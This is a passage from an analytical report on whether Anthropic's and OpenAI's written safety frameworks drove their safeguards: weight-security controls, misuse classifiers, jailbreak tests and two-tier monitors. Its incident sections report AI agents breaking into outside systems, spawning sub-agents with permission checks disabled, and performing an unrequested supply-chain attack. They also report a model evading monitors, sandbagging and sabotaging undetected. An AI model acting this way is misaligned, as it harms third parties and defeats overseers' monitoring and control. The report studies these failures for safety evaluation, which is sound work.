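Karnofsky gave a fuller account in February 2026 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the effect on security a mixture of success and failure. He believes the RSP prompted a concerted effort across the company and sped up the growth of its security capacity, which he thinks was good. In practice, much of the effort went into a handful of measures, especially the egress controls. He considers those "a pretty good bet" but accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

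Karnofsky worries that this focus led the company to neglect what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attack. In July 2023, Anthropic had warned that it can be tempting to give security a low priority when everything is going well. Karnofsky describes a less obvious failure, in which a company works hard on security but puts too much of that work into one ambitious project. An intruder will look for the weakest point, which is more likely to be a neglected server than the control everyone has been working on.

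Karnofsky also reports that staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees. He thinks the stricter goal was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the more lenient one even without measures like the egress controls.

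The text gave some support to the stricter reading until the insider amendment, which made the lenient reading plainly correct. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic comfortably met the amended standard, and its most distinctive control went beyond what the standard required. That makes it easier to believe the company complied, but it also makes compliance less of an achievement.

### Changes in 2026

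Anthropic named ten controls in its February 2026 report and described some in more detail than before. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The company's systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a thief using a stolen login from elsewhere should be unable to perform them. Another control stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. However, Anthropic now wrote that ASL-3 safeguards "aim to be" highly protective, and it called its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid".

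The August report also listed ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic had removed caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six. In the February list, it had marked such a redaction only on two-party approval. The increase in redactions could mean that the controls had more gaps, or that the company had become more candid in the private version. Either way, a control on the public list may not work everywhere.

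Anthropic also gave reasons to expect that protecting the weights will get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as the company restricts other ways to get a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly or making it harder to train an imitation on the model's answers. Controls that were adequate in 2025 could therefore become inadequate even if no one weakens them.

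The company's later priorities are consistent with Karnofsky's worry about ordinary security. One of Anthropic's current goals, "Leveling up across the board", is to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026, it added the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying computing platform because it was building more of its own data centres. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company had postponed part of a more ambitious project from May until September so that the people involved could work on these broader improvements.

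That project explored what working under extreme security would be like, including on isolated networks with almost no outside connection. In 2025, Anthropic had described egress limits as a step towards such isolation. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security meant to go with them.

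eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* adds that the company reduced standing access to systems containing weights and customer data, and began blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. (It also moved some engineers to security work for a time.) Both changes are welcome, but they raise a question about the earlier controls. If Anthropic still had standing access to reduce in 2026, it had either not fully carried out its October 2024 plan to remove permanent high-privilege access to the weights or let such access build up again.

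Blocking outbound traffic by default is also a more basic measure than limiting its speed. Some of the clusters may never have held weights, so this does not show that the 2025 egress limits were missing where they mattered. But it is the sort of thing one would expect if Anthropic had prioritized the experimental control over some of the ordinary ones.

### Security incidents since May 2025

None of the incidents Anthropic has disclosed since activating ASL-3 involved the theft of weights, and most provide little evidence about whether such a theft would succeed. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview in April 2026 did not reach any weights or customer data. The key let them send requests to the model but not copy it, so the incident tested Anthropic's control over who can use its models, not its protection of the weights.

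In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. It explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that another company's misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during the institute's own tests, in which testers had deliberately given it internet access. None of these incidents tested how well the model weights were protected, because the models were attacking outside targets from test environments.

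The three incidents from July are relevant to how quickly Anthropic notices trouble. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A thief copying at 1 megabyte a second, the slowest rate in the invented example above, could copy the weights nearly four times in 90 days. Egress limits depend on quick detection, and Anthropic was slow to detect these incidents, though it presumably watches the systems that hold its weights much more closely than it watched those tests.

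An incident inside Anthropic comes closest to a test of the security around the weights. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the problem only because of the deletions. It believes the agent made a mistake but can't confirm this because it had no log of the employee's AI use.

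The deletions show that software could act on a sensitive cluster without anyone watching, a gap a thief could use. They did not test whether the egress limits or two-party approval would have stopped a thief, because nobody was trying to steal anything. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its automated monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

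Anthropic let an outsider, a member of METR's staff, attack that monitoring for three weeks in early 2026. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic disclosed this result without publishing instructions for getting past the monitors. It could likewise disclose how long its hired attackers tried to steal the weights and how far they got.

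## OpenAI's safeguards for models rated High and Critical

OpenAI has also had to apply its own requirements to models it was about to release. It did so for biology in July 2025, for cybersecurity in February 2026, and for a more dangerous level of hacking ability in August 2026. The August case is the most informative because OpenAI stopped some of its research. It is also the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems a few weeks earlier.

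### High and Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, governed all three cases. The definition of Critical hacking ability that OpenAI quoted in September 2026 matches the one in this version almost word for word. The framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model rated Critical creates a kind of threat that has no precedent.

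OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because a model able to break into well-defended systems could do serious damage from inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

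OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that the two levels map to "specific operational commitments". The commitments are fairly specific about when safeguards are due, but much less specific about how good they must be. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the High standard, which is to sufficiently minimize the risk, has almost no content because that would be the right goal at any level of danger. An appendix to the framework lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, such as measuring the time it takes to patch a jailbreak, but OpenAI warns that the list is not a definitive checklist.

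As of 2025, OpenAI had not defined a safeguard standard for Critical models. It would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### Biology at High

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other tools on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, it accepted the safeguard requirement before showing that the model reached the threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls.

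OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tiers of misuse monitors. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on a sensitive subject. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the risk the answer poses and blocks dangerous answers. The second tier checks only what the first has flagged, so a harmful answer gets through if either tier misses it. For example, if the first flagged 95 per cent of harmful answers and the second recognized 90 per cent of those (both figures are invented), together they would block about 86 per cent. Refusal training partly compensates by reducing the number of harmful answers the monitors have to catch.

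When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI also reviews it more closely, using automated systems and sometimes a person. The company can then tighten the filters for that user, cut off access to the model's biological abilities, or ban the account. This matters because OpenAI assumes that someone trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and would risk detection each time.

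On that assumption, OpenAI is relatively unconcerned about a single answer that slips past one layer. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". That goal is close to Anthropic's target of "significant obstacles", and both are weak against an attacker who needs only a little help. Creating friction is also a more modest aim than sufficiently minimizing the risk, unless one assumes that friction will stop nearly everyone who tries.

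OpenAI's later tests suggest that refusal training alone gave little protection against skilled attackers until Astra, which it released in September 2026. The company used automated attackers to write prompts designed to get past its earlier models' refusals. On the most dangerous biology questions, Astra resisted 98 per cent of these attacks, compared with about 12 per cent for GPT-5.5 and about 10 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra.

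The comparison overstates Astra's improvement, because the attackers had practised on the older models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognize them. OpenAI ran the tests without its monitors, which the older models depended on heavily in ordinary use. Astra also did better in outside tests with safeguards switched on, refusing 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

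The biology requirement stayed in place, though only three months passed between the revised framework and the launch. It probably helped cause the safeguards, since OpenAI began strengthening them as its models neared the threshold. Anthropic launched similar protections that May, which may have added some pressure. Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether OpenAI met the requirement, because the phrase "sufficiently minimize" gives them no standard for measuring the results.

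### Cybersecurity at High

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. This was again a precaution, and OpenAI had again started preparing early. According to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*, the scores of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach High and described protections that included access controls, monitoring and outside red-teaming.

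Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. An engineer who finds a flaw in a company's software often has to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, to show that the flaw is worth fixing. A filter that blocks all exploits would also block this defensive work.

OpenAI lets approved users do more security work through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Individuals verify their identity, and organizations apply on behalf of their teams. OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks the most dangerous requests. Users of one tier, Daybreak Blue, must also turn on extra protection for their accounts.

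The programme greatly expands what a user can do. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5 per cent of tasks that called for a demonstration exploit under the ordinary safeguards, and 90 per cent with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks like those companies commission against themselves, the figure rose from 8 to 66 per cent. These results show that the filters block most of the dangerous work, but also that someone who steals a trusted account or obtains one by deception can do most of it.

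Shortly after the launch, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly California's new AI safety law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The framework is open to different readings. Besides filters against misuse, it requires protection against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's or user's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. But it describes this danger as arising together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. A developer could argue that a model without this autonomy does not need the protection, although the requirement makes no such exception.

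In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the incident, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that its internal monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools.

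The text of the High requirement for cybersecurity did not change after April 2025. OpenAI's early preparations suggest that the requirement helped bring about the safeguards, and the company had a commercial reason not to restrict paying customers in this way. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it met the half of the requirement that covers outside users, but its case on internal use is much weaker. It is debatable whether a test with more than a thousand agents counts as a large-scale deployment, but the clause exists to prevent this kind of accident.

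### Astra and the missing standard

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

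OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter controls, and let the rest continue. It told Axios that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required (*Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But the framework calls for a halt, rather than a slowdown, until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard.

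OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that the duty to halt may not have applied in August, because OpenAI did not determine that Astra was Critical until 1 September. This is hard to reconcile with the framework, which requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. The second is that the new controls were the missing standard, since nothing in the text obliges OpenAI to publish one. This is more plausible, but it means that OpenAI wrote the standard at about the time it had to apply it. Nobody outside the company can say whether OpenAI would have set a higher standard in 2025, when it had no product waiting for release.

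OpenAI had expected to update the framework before releasing Astra, but it released Astra in September under the old text. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI was stricter about the rating itself. In its own tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and took control of the machine after 29 hours, though experts later found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also broke through the defences of an operating system within 12 hours. But the Critical threshold refers to "many" such systems, and Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to argue that Astra was only High and so avoid the demands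 on its research. It rated Astra Critical anyway, which counts against the suspicion that developers understate their models' capabilities to escape their own rules.

### What OpenAI added, and for how long it stopped

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to address both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorized. The table lists the main measures from OpenAI's August and September accounts and the event OpenAI links to each.

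| Measure | Event to which OpenAI links it |
|---|---|
| Stop to research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face, immediately afterwards |
| Two-week pause in some frontier training | Hugging Face |
| Stronger isolation of research systems from each other and the internet | Both; the strictest level for Astra because it might be Critical |
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Both |
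| Monitoring of every other use of Astra with tools | Possible Critical rating |
| Encryption and tighter access for stored copies of Astra | Possible Critical rating |
| Alignment tests that Astra must pass before employees can use it widely | Possible Critical rating |
| Monitoring of customers' use of Astra with tools | Critical rating |
| Advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers only | Critical rating; extends the earlier access programme |

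OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) until 28 August. On 18 August, a significant number of other Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

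OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors, compared with about 1 per cent for Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, which do a much narrower job. Simple detectors check every token for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Anything they flag goes to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

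OpenAI began the public rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organizations. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks that called for a demonstration exploit under ordinary safeguards, and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a competing cause

OpenAI began to rebuild its research systems because of the break-in, which did not involve Astra, and before it suspected that Astra was Critical. It would very probably have isolated those systems and paused some training even without a framework. Its agents had attacked another company, and it had strong reasons to prevent another attack, including legal liability and the safety of its own network.

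The framework is more likely to have led to the measures that OpenAI applied to Astra alone. The clearest example is the monitoring of every use of Astra with tools, because OpenAI had already decided what to monitor in general and widened it on 7 August specifically because of the possible Critical rating. The encryption and the tests before wider internal use also followed that finding. However, a company with no written rules might have done much the same if it had learned that its next model could break into a browser by itself, so soon after its agents had attacked a real target.

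The speed of the work supports this division. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to finding the safeguards sufficient for release in 25 days, partly because it had started the work in July. Some of the protection is older, since OpenAI credits part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in its initial training data, which must have come well before August.

The July break-in may also have made OpenAI apply its framework more strictly, because a company whose agents have just attacked a third party will find it easier to accept a burdensome rating and harder to explain a lenient one. The break-in may therefore have made new controls urgent, while the framework may have given OpenAI a reason to extend them to Astra's whole development. This is still weaker evidence of the framework's influence than if OpenAI had built the same controls without a recent incident.

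### Whether the Critical safeguards were sufficient

The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decided that they were sufficient. Outsiders tested parts of the system, but OpenAI made the overall judgment itself.

The evidence that the safeguards limit misuse is fairly strong. Four private red-teaming organizations attacked them with more information than an ordinary user would have, including which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that OpenAI counted as serious, meaning one that opened up forbidden subjects without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it acted to block them.

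The evidence on unauthorized actions is more mixed. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left a shortcut through the surrounding security systems, as in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. But a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in an evaluation 8.83 per cent of the time, compared with 2.56 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

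However, the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for and that was outside its assigned targets, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers might have stopped many of these attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of whatever it attempts. But the result makes it hard to rely on Astra's better alignment alone.

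The remaining safeguard is monitoring, and Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in an unusual way, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases and Sol in 16.1 per cent, for reasoning of similar length. A model with this much control over its written reasoning could leave out the parts that would reveal misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

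OpenAI had foreseen this problem in its framework, which suggests that the case for a High or Critical model's safeguards should hold up even if the model can undermine them. OpenAI replies that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when told to, and that the company found no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. These are reasons to think the danger was limited in September 2026, but they don't show that the monitors would catch a model trying to avoid them.

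The safeguards also have gaps. The monitors run alongside the model, so a harmful action can finish before they intervene. For some requests from outside software, OpenAI can detect a problem but cannot link the requests together or stop the conversation automatically.

OpenAI kept to its threshold for Astra, even though doing so went against its short-term interest. However, it had no standard for the safeguards to keep to until it needed one, and the halt became a partial pause. OpenAI has good evidence that it met its requirement on misuse, but not yet on unauthorized actions. The requirement led OpenAI to build some of the controls, but probably less than half.

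### Incidents and reviews after the release

In September, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The new monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later, but the new isolation controls had failed. OpenAI had said in August that it designed its network controls so that one compromised component would not be enough to give access to the internet, yet a single misconfiguration was apparently enough.

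OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. That would have left plenty of time even if staff needed another half hour to act. But OpenAI built the system with this incident in mind, so the replay is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would detect other kinds of attack.

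After further incidents, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), by December it was describing this pause in the past tense, which suggests that the work had resumed. In the same statement, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits that developers could cross only after proving their safeguards were adequate. It wanted the conditions for crossing the first limit to focus on how well developers can monitor their models, an ability that had declined with Astra. It did not specify who would enforce the limits.

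In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI described a safety review at each stage from training to release and a rule that frontier models train without live internet access. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. These safeguards improve on those in place in the summer, but this account of them comes from OpenAI, and the reviewers are its own advisory group and board committee.

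### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In late September it shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of how it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

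OpenAI judged that the safeguards for the first Astra were ready within a month, but it delayed GPT-6.1 because that model's safeguards were not. The delay is better evidence that OpenAI followed its requirement than any of the three releases, because a company that relaxed its standard whenever a model fell short would have released GPT-6.1. It is not evidence that requirements produce safeguards, since the missing protection was reliable behaviour in the model itself, which OpenAI did not yet know how to achieve in time.

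OpenAI could also wait more easily than in August, because it was already selling the first Astra. And it referred to its "safety standards" in general, many of which it had tightened after Hugging Face, so the framework may not have been what stopped the release.

Despite shelving that model, OpenAI released another one rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. The model was built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said it had helped to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Vetting customers can limit who uses a dangerous skill, but it protects much less against a model that exceeds its instructions, since the model may do so for a trustworthy customer too.

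## Whether the requirement caused the work

OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after its own agents broke into another company, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of that work its framework caused. Anthropic's misuse classifiers are a better test of whether a written requirement can make a developer build something it would otherwise have skipped, put off or built less well. When Anthropic released them in May 2025, no law required them and no disclosed incident had made them urgent.

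### Karnofsky's account from inside

Holden Karnofsky gives the most direct testimony. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic made its models more robust to jailbreaks, on the subjects the classifiers cover, than it would have without "something very much like the RSP".

According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks. But he attributes much of the result to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap and reliable, and adapt those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate requests had been blocked and decide whom to exempt. The cloud companies that host Claude had to run the same classifiers under the same rules. These jobs fell to departments with different managers,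 and many of the people involved had more pressing work and their own views about what was dangerous.

Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, only some of these people would have made the effort, and the resulting protection would have been weak. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose six teams each have to do their part, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all six succeed is about 26 per cent. If a public commitment raises each team's chance to 95 per cent, the chance that all six succeed rises to about 74 per cent.

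The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might weaken the protection and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky concedes that companies often manage projects that need many departments, but he argues that this goal was an odd one for a business, and his "strong impression" is that the RSP is why it got such priority. Anthropic gives a similar reason for publishing safety goals in 2026, since many of them need people to coordinate across reporting lines. Still, the coordination was far from complete. The Next Web reported that the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

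Karnofsky says the requirement also continued to have an effect after the launch. Anthropic wrote its safeguards report of May 2025 to explain to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says the company learned from writing it where its defences were weakest. Since then, when staff have discussed exemptions or changes to the classifiers, people have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This probably discourages careless changes, but an explanation can be easy to give, and having to give one did not stop Anthropic from cutting back its offline monitoring.

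Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether the robustness was worth all the energy it took. He says the researchers might have found something better to do, but he thinks the classifiers were a good choice because the project was fairly quick and produced something useful. A commenter replying to his post doubted that the RSP had achieved much here. The commenter, who had spent only about five hours thinking about the question, believed that about 10 hours of effort would break nearly any model, which is very little for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. Even if the commenter is right, the RSP could still have caused the work, but the work would have improved safety less than Karnofsky hopes.

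Karnofsky has reasons to see the policy as influential. He helped to invent this kind of policy, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. He had begun advising the company about a year after it adopted the policy, around the time it announced that its teams were building the classifiers, so he may know only from colleagues why researchers first chose the problem. He was much better placed to observe the coordination, so that part of his testimony deserves more weight.

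His account also suits the change he was defending. When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it dropped the idea that it would delay models as needed to meet its safety targets, and relied on public goals instead. Karnofsky argues that the old policy also got most of its force from a public goal that everyone at the company knew leadership supported. But the commenter reports hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment. Employees who believed this were also motivated to finish the classifiers to avoid delaying a launch. The success of 2025 therefore doesn't show that a public goal would have been enough on its own.

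Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), also claims that the RSP led the company to develop stronger safeguards, and adds that the company could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost. The announcement appeared on the same day as Karnofsky's post and defends the same change, so it provides little independent confirmation.

Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the original classifier paper, led Anthropic's safeguards research until he left the company. He wrote in his farewell post that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. The quoted passage does not mention the RSP. A safeguard that wasn't formally required would be easy to drop under such pressures, which fits Karnofsky's account. But Sharma's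 words would also fit a company whose formal requirements gave its safety staff little protection.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic adopts the RSP, including a test for ASL-3 deployment |
| October 2024 | Version 2.0 takes effect; Anthropic describes plans for real-time classifiers |
| January 2025 | Anthropic's researchers publish the first classifier paper |
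| February 2025 | Anthropic holds the public jailbreak challenge and releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| After that release | Anthropic decides to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with the protections |

Anthropic committed itself to a demanding misuse test more than a year before it described the classifiers, which rules out the explanation that it built them for its own reasons and then wrote a requirement to match. That explanation is harder to rule out for the 2024 wording, which is the one Anthropic applied, because on the day that wording took effect Anthropic wrote that its teams were already developing and building the deployment safeguards.

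The date of the security plans is slightly less certain. Anthropic lists them under October 2024, but NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* presented several of them as new on 31 March 2025, the day version 2.1 took effect. The reporters may have mistaken older text on an updated page for news. The discrepancy matters little for the classifiers, because the research paper appeared in January.

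The policy came before the classifiers, but both may have had a common cause. Leaders who fear that AI will help terrorists are more likely both to write a strict policy and to build good filters. The company's models were also getting better at biology, which would have given such leaders a reason to act in 2025 even if they had not written a policy in 2023.

An episode from February 2025 suggests that the policy influenced launch decisions. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that safety staff warned chief executive Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was about to release the model and was closing a funding round at a valuation of more than $61 billion. Amodei delayed the release for further tests, a decision he called "painful". After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than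 they had feared.

If the tests had given the opposite result, the RSP would have required ASL-3 safeguards or a stopgap. Anthropic says that after this launch it decided to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model, partly to have them ready before they were needed. This is how a forcing function should work, since a company that has narrowly avoided a long delay has a good reason to finish the safeguards early. But Amodei might have ordered a week of tests even without a policy, because his staff had warned him about biological weapons.

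The last-minute amendment about insiders in May 2025 is indirect evidence of the same pressure, since Anthropic would have had little reason to amend a rule it felt free to ignore. The amendment weakens the claim that the requirement held, but somewhat strengthens the claim that the requirement influenced what Anthropic did.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Opus 4 had the ASL-3 protections, while Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2. The company explained that Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 4 on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Opus 4 was stronger at tasks involved in acquiring a virus, behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, and was better at using tools. Sonnet 4 was a more modest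 improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did not approach the threshold.

This is the cleanest comparison available because the two models came from the same company on the same day, with the same leadership, laws, competitors and public mood. Anthropic added the classifiers only where its policy called for them. It could presumably have put them on Sonnet 4 too, since they already existed and it had tried them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a bounty programme before the launch. If it had added them mainly to reassure the public or prepare for regulation, one would expect them on both models.

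The pattern largely continued with later models, but Anthropic kept the protections on Opus 4 even after a trial result was below its threshold. By then the classifiers were much cheaper to run, and the company may have wanted to keep them regardless of the policy.

The main weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic ran the tests and decided which model might have crossed the threshold. If it had wanted to avoid the extra cost and false positives of adding the safeguards to Sonnet 4, it could have interpreted an uncertain result as falling below the threshold. Nothing suggests that it did, and its explanation of the gap between the models is specific, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

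Even if Anthropic judged both models perfectly, the written rule would still require more protection for the more dangerous one. A careful company with no framework would also protect that model first, especially if the protection made it more expensive to run. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Anthropic based its safeguards on its assessment of the danger, and weaker evidence that it based them on the policy. The coverage at launch fits this reading, because the first classifiers on Opus 4 addressed only part of what the threshold included. Both models also came out after Anthropic had built the classifiers, so the comparison only concerns where it used them.

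Comparing types of misuse within one system avoids some of these problems. Davies of the UK AI Security Institute found one system's safeguards much easier to break for other harmful content than for biological misuse, so the developer knew how to build stronger defences but had not extended them to everything. Frameworks tend to set requirements for biological weapons but not for most other misuse. The gap is therefore consistent with requirements driving the work, but also with developers worrying most about biological weapons.

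### Other developers' filters

If written requirements matter, developers with firmer requirements should have better safeguards. By late 2025, at least four leading developers used some kind of filter against biological misuse. They differed more in what they had promised and how much evidence they gave than in whether they used a filter.

| Developer | Written commitment in 2025 | Filters | Published evidence |
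|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Robustness to persistent misuse, with seven criteria | Input and output classifiers from May 2025 | Detailed, with red-team results |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk at High | Two tiers of monitors | Fairly detailed |
| Google DeepMind | A framework broadly similar to Anthropic's | Classifiers | Almost none |
| xAI | A February draft that listed filters as an option | Filters for biological and chemical weapons | Very little |

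The assessments of evidence for 2025 largely follow *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable outlines of their plans and decent evidence of robustness, but not a complete case for safety. Google DeepMind had not said whether its classifiers blocked harmful answers. xAI had not explained what its filters were or how well they worked, and the post called the company's claims dubious.

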